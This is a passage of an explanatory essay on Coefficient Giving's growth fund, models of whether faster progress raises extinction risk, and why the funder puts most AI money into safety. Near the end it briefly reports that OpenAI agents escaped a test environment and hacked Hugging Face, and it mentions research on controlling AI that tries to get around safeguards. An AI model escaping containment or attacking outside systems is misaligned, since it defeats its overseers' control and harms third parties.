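Under the 2% discount rate in Clancy's report, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds roughly 2% to humanity's total exposure. A lasting cut of about 2% in the yearly extinction risk would offset that increase. Clancy guesses that better science would cut the risk by about 0.26% without any special effort.

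The fund's effect on science is much smaller than a year of progress. Suppose its grants made the world's science 0.16% more effective for a year, which is roughly what $40 million has to achieve to pass the present bar. They would bring the danger forward by about 14 hours, and to offset that, the biosecurity work would have to cut the yearly risk by one part in 30,000. A few million dollars a year could plausibly do that, so 20% may well be enough. But the grants might speed up dangerous biology more than other fields, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what was funded.

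### Whether progress brings the end closer

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a broader doubt about progress of every kind. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he asks what would happen if all of civilisation moved ahead by a year, and answers that the outcome depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose that humanity has nine years left, and that wellbeing rises by one point a year from 1 to 9, for a total of 45. Now suppose that progress jumps ahead by a year, so that the first year scores 2. If an asteroid kills everyone on the same date as before, the nine years score 2 to 10, and the total rises to 54. But if an invention kills everyone, it arrives a year earlier too. That leaves only eight years, scoring 2 to 9, and the total falls to 44, even though each of those years is better than it would have been.

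In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives general formulas for the value of advancing progress. Let v₀ be the value of a year at today's level, v_τ the value of a year at humanity's end, and δt the amount of time by which progress is advanced. If the end date doesn't change, the gain is about (v_τ − v₀)δt. If the end also comes earlier by δt, the loss is about v₀δt. Neither amount grows with the length of the future, so advancing progress may add little long-run value compared with making humanity last longer. Open Philanthropy funded this work with a grant.

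Ord sees a promising way to save the case for progress. In the example, the possible gain is 9 and the possible loss is 1, so progress breaks even if there is a 10% chance that the end date doesn't move. If this argument fails, he would favour speeding up some kinds of progress, perhaps moral and institutional, over others, and possibly delaying science and technology.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner reach a much more favourable answer. They argue that faster technological progress can raise the yearly risk of catastrophe and still lower the risk that one ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose humanity is 100 years from a safe level of technology, and each of those years carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast,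 the dangerous period lasts 50 years, and the total risk falls to about 7% even if the yearly risk rises to 0.15%.

Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), give the formula for the yearly risk in this model:

yearly risk = constant × C^ε × x^β

Here C is consumption, x is the share of output that society consumes instead of giving it up for safety, and ε and β set how strongly C and x affect the risk. Growth raises C, which raises the risk. But richer people gain less from consuming a bit more and have more to lose by dying, so they choose a lower x. The risk can rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes it start falling sooner. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

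They allow for exceptions, such as extreme policy failures or cases where speeding up adds danger directly. In the original paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the model because it ties risk to how much people consume, while new technology is a more likely source of the worst risks. Engineered viruses fit that objection well, since the danger could come from a particular experiment, and doing it sooner wouldn't make it any safer.

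In Clancy's main model, faster science makes the danger start sooner but something outside science ends it, so people spend longer at risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, progress also makes the danger end sooner. The forecasting tournament slightly supports their view, since both groups of forecasters expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, the experts by nearly 70%. But nobody asked them whether science would be the reason. Neither Ord's argument nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is Berger's own, and he doesn't base his case for growth on the hope that it will make extinction less likely.

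### When the new technology is AI

The funder first tried to calculate this kind of trade-off in the 2015 post, using AI as the case. GiveWell drew on a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. If safe AI would end the other risks, getting it a year sooner would reduce them by about 0.16 points. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, losing one of those years would add about 0.125 points, so getting AI sooner would be slightly safer. The staff had little confidence in the survey's numbers, and the conclusion reverses if losing a year of research adds 0.17 points instead.

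Davidson was firmer in his later report. He calculated that research could be worth over 100 times his usual estimate if it hastened a technology that greatly sped up growth, such as AI that can do research by itself. He still didn't recommend funding such research. He wrote that if such a technology is likely within the next century, Open Philanthropy sees a stronger case for reducing its long-term risks than for hastening it.

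## Why most of the AI money goes to safety

Coefficient Giving still puts making AI safer ahead of making it arrive sooner. Berger and Oehlsen defend this choice in their 2025 essay. They think AI will probably do a great deal of good, but they also think a donor can make more difference by funding safety, because companies already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable and far less on preventing the worst outcomes.

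### How safety can help progress

Berger and Oehlsen don't accept that safety and progress are opposites. They quote Jason Crawford, a leading advocate of Progress Studies, who counts safety as one of the ways a technology can get better, like speed or cost. They also list ways in which work on safety can help technology advance:

- It can prevent a disaster big enough to stop progress altogether, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI.
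- It can keep the public willing to accept a technology. They say that the backlash after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, kept new plants from opening for 30 years.
- It can make a technology more useful. Self-driving cars have advanced largely by becoming safer.
- It can be an achievement in itself. The engineers of the moon landings also had to bring the astronauts home.

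They have four reasons for funding AI safety, and the main one is preventing catastrophe. A car company already has strong reasons to stop its cars from crashing, so it doesn't need a donor to pay for that.

The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. Dozens of American reactors under construction in 1979 opened over the following years. New orders dried up, but they had already been collapsing before the accident because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. The accident probably made a recovery much harder.

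Later in the essay, Berger and Oehlsen say that today's restrictions on nuclear energy go too far. If they're right, better safety at Three Mile Island might have prevented a backlash against the industry, but safety rules then did some of the damage. Similarly, AI safety donors help the technology survive when they fund research that prevents an accident, but they could contribute to an overreaction when they fund a campaign for regulation.

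In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say they want rules in proportion to the risk, and they are usually sceptical of rules that target smaller harms. They speak well of California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices.

Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge other conflicts between safety and progress. Sensible rules can outlive their purpose. The National Environmental Policy Act dates from 1970, when air and water pollution were severe, and the long reviews it requires now often delay clean energy projects. Competition can lead companies to do too little about safety. AI companies could guard their systems better against theft by foreign governments, for example, but the work would take up researchers' time and slow the companies down. And nobody can know in advance what a discovery will lead to. Berger and Oehlsen admit they have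 no simple answer to these problems, and they look for a workable balance as each one comes up.

### Paying for what markets neglect

Their rule for dividing the money, which also guides the growth fund, is to pay for valuable things that markets neglect. No company can capture the full value of preventing an AI catastrophe, just as none can capture the full value of a basic discovery.

Berger and Oehlsen give three reasons for putting most of their AI money into safety. The worst outcomes would be extremely bad, markets neglect opportunities to prevent them, and the funder is very small compared with everyone else who pays for AI. Another $100 million would barely affect the race to build better models, but it would make a large difference in a field as small as safety.

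A company that spends more on safety pays the full cost, while everyone benefits, including its rivals, and it risks falling behind them. Many current and former employees of leading AI companies have said they would like to move more cautiously but feel trapped in a race. Governments could change these incentives but have been slow to act.

Spending most of the AI money on safety is compatible with optimism about AI. Berger and Oehlsen think the median outcome, the middle one when all the possibilities are ranked from worst to best, is "likely (very) positive". If AI had a 90% chance of making everyone far richer and healthier and a 10% chance of killing everyone, the median would be excellent, but it would still make sense to spend most of the money on reducing the 10% risk.

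Neglect alone doesn't justify funding, since people may neglect a problem because nobody knows what to do about it. For years this was partly true of AI safety. Berger writes in his letter for Coefficient Giving that more capable AI has made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment. By early 2025, he says, the field was short of money and skilled people rather than useful lines of research.

Coefficient Giving also funds some of the benefits of AI that markets neglect. It supports vaccine research for diseases such as syphilis and hepatitis C by David Baker, a Nobel Prize winner whose laboratory uses AI to design proteins. The growth fund supports research and advocacy on skilled immigration, partly so that the United States and other democracies can attract the best AI researchers. Immigration fits the rule less well than vaccines, because AI companies want to hire these people and can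 afford to lobby for visas themselves.

The focus on danger led some people to think that the funder opposed AI, or even technology in general. In October 2025 it tried to correct that impression by renaming its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that the staff were strongly in favour of technology and wanted the name to cover work on AI's benefits too. But they dropped no area of work and didn't change how they chose grants. The vast majority of the work they fund still aims to prevent catastrophes, so people who disliked the programme because of what it funded had little reason to change their minds.

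Smith reports that the funder's ties to effective altruism have made it a target for critics in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated. If those critics are right, rules that slow AI down also delay new medicines and higher incomes. Berger can't dismiss this objection, because his own case for growth depends on small changes in the pace of progress mattering a great deal. For his position to hold, safety funding has to reduce risk a lot while delaying progress only a little. That is more plausible for technical research than for regulation.

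### How the sums compare

Coefficient Giving made $46 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, about as much as the growth fund spends in a year. In 2025 it made more than 200 such grants totaling $157 million, nearly four times the growth fund's yearly budget. That total doesn't include grants for AI policy. According to Smith, one grant gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to get around the safeguards.

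These amounts are still small compared with what others spend. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors give about 20 times as much to fighting climate change as to AI safety. Berger and Oehlsen put spending on AI data centres at over $200 billion in 2024 and cite a forecast that it will reach $1 trillion by 2027.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Growth fund, per year | about $40 million |
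| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants, 2024 | $46 million |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants, 2025 | $157 million |
| All philanthropy for AI safety, 2024 (implied by the climate comparison) | roughly $450–750 million |
| All philanthropy for climate, 2023 | $9–15 billion |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2024 | over $200 billion |

Good Ventures' share of the growth fund is about $20 million a year. Adding that to the technical AI safety grants of 2025 would increase them by only about an eighth. This is less than some effective altruists might hope. They expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and think that money and staff should move from other causes to AI safety.

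Good Ventures is also not the best source for some of this money. Coefficient Giving staff say they can usually find AI safety grants for other donors that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last dollar. Policy groups need a mix of funders, and some conservative groups don't suit Good Ventures. Staff time is also short. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise much in 2026, because he would rather have staff spend time starting organisations that could use far more money later.

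These points mean that safety loses less from the growth funding, but they don't show that growth is the better use of $20 million. Berger says the aim has been for the last dollar in each fund to do roughly the same amount of good. But his staff don't use the 1X scale to score work on catastrophic risks, so outsiders can't check whether the last dollar for AI safety does as much good as the last dollar for growth, and the staff can't be very sure either.

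### Whether growth policy speeds up AI

Some of the growth fund's work probably helps AI companies. They need researchers, and their data centres need electricity, so easier visas and faster permits for power plants could help them build better systems sooner. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney writes that expertise in infrastructure permits can turn out to be critical for understanding what delays AI data centres.

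Anyone who wants AI to slow down has good reason to object to this. One possible defence is that visas mainly decide where AI researchers work, and Berger and Oehlsen think it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. But Berger's own case for skilled immigration is that talented people achieve more after they move to the United States. If that is true of mathematicians, it is probably true of AI researchers too, and immigration then speeds up the whole field. (Some of them will work on safety, which helps.)

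The fund's small budget is also a weak defence. Berger funds policy work because a cheap campaign can influence far larger amounts of spending, and that applies to data centres as much as to science agencies.

A rough calculation is more reassuring. Suppose the fund's grants made AI progress 0.1% faster. Each year of progress would take about nine hours less, and the world would lose that time to prepare. At the 2024 rate of giving, donors pay for less than $1 million of safety work in nine hours. If the effect were ten times as large, the lost work would still be worth less than $8 million, a small fraction of the $157 million in technical safety grants. But this leaves out safety work by companies and governments, and money can't always make up for lost time, for example when a legislature needs to pass a law.

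The funder has been unsure for years whether speeding up AI would be good. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, who leads their AI governance work, asked whether faster AI development would help, perhaps because economic growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or would leave too little time to test safeguards. Their essay on progress and safety describes reserving a fifth of metascience money to offset biological risk, but none of the immigration or energy money to offset risk from AI.

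### How Berger changed his mind

In a 2021 interview, when he still led only the health and wellbeing half of the organisation, Berger said he was glad that his colleagues worked on AI. But he found it hard to connect the enormous stakes they described with the practical work they could fund, such as training a language model not to swear. The colleagues who worked on the long-term future were spending well below their budget because they couldn't find enough good projects. He also worried that warnings could backfire, and mentioned Michael Nielsen's suggestion that early concern about AI's dangers had helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and so had sped the technology up.

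By March 2026 he had changed his mind about the pace of AI. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, but it kept going. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, though he adds in a footnote that this kind of reasoning can drive bubbles.

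In September he told Smith that the early bets on AI "look quite prescient". Two months earlier, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to study the breach, including Redwood Research. Berger said this kind of expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

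The investigation is good evidence that early grants built skills that a leading AI company later needed. It doesn't show whether the grants have made a catastrophe less likely, and Berger is judging his own organisation's record. His change of mind about the speed of AI is much better supported, since he had expected a slowdown that never came.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a problem with relying on donors for this work. Much of the new money that Coefficient Giving hopes for would come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If the shares fall, there will be less money for scrutinising AI companies. These donors could also lose money if strict rules hurt the companies, so they have a stake in what the researchers find. The problem is mostly in the future, because a Facebook fortune still supplies most of the funding.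 Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He thinks donors have a natural role in this work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

### What fast AI means for the growth fund

The staff of the Abundance and Growth Fund argue that if invention speeds up, removing the approvals and permits that delay new technology becomes more valuable. For example, Watney points out that AI may identify many more promising drugs without being able to simulate everything that happens in a human body, so companies would still need slow and expensive clinical trials. If AI triples the number of drugs worth testing, a year's delay in trials holds up three times as many drugs.

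But fast AI progress weakens other parts of the case for growth. If AI does much of the research, better ways of funding human scientists are worth less. Housing reforms that take decades to bring benefits also matter less if AI makes everyone rich first. Someone who now expects fast progress, as Berger does, should probably favour work on clinical trials and energy permits over metascience and housing.

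In July 2026, Coefficient Giving hired Watney to oversee US AI policy, the growth fund and government relations, which brought its work on growth and AI policy closer together. Muehlhauser, who had run the US AI policy grants, helped recruit him and plans to hand that work over. Clancy says in Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that very few people have such broad experience of national policy in both growth and AI.

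Watney thinks both jobs depend on competent government, because officials who can respond quickly to a new cyber threat are also more likely to speed up trials for AI-designed drugs. He wants Congress to spend about $84 million a year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that assesses AI progress. He also suggests an agency to investigate AI accidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Watney writes that he takes catastrophic risks seriously and isn't at all confident that the world is on track to handle them. He adds that lasting AI rules may need a broad coalition, which will be easier to build around reforms that visibly improve people's lives.

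This is a sensible political strategy, but competent officials still have to decide how much checking to do. The growth fund mostly wants less checking before approval, while AI safety often requires more. Watney borrows Nielsen's comparison with fire safety, in which building codes helped make the world safer, but some housing reformers want to relax parts of those codes. A person in charge of both programmes is more likely to notice such conflicts, though he may also be tempted to play them down.

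Coefficient Giving has also begun to look for ways to make AI useful to the world's poorest people. In July 2026, it invited proposals on Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI, and expected to give $10 million to $30 million. People who live on a few dollars a day can't pay AI companies to work on their problems, so this is a clear case of funding work that markets neglect. Even $30 million would be less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety in 2025.
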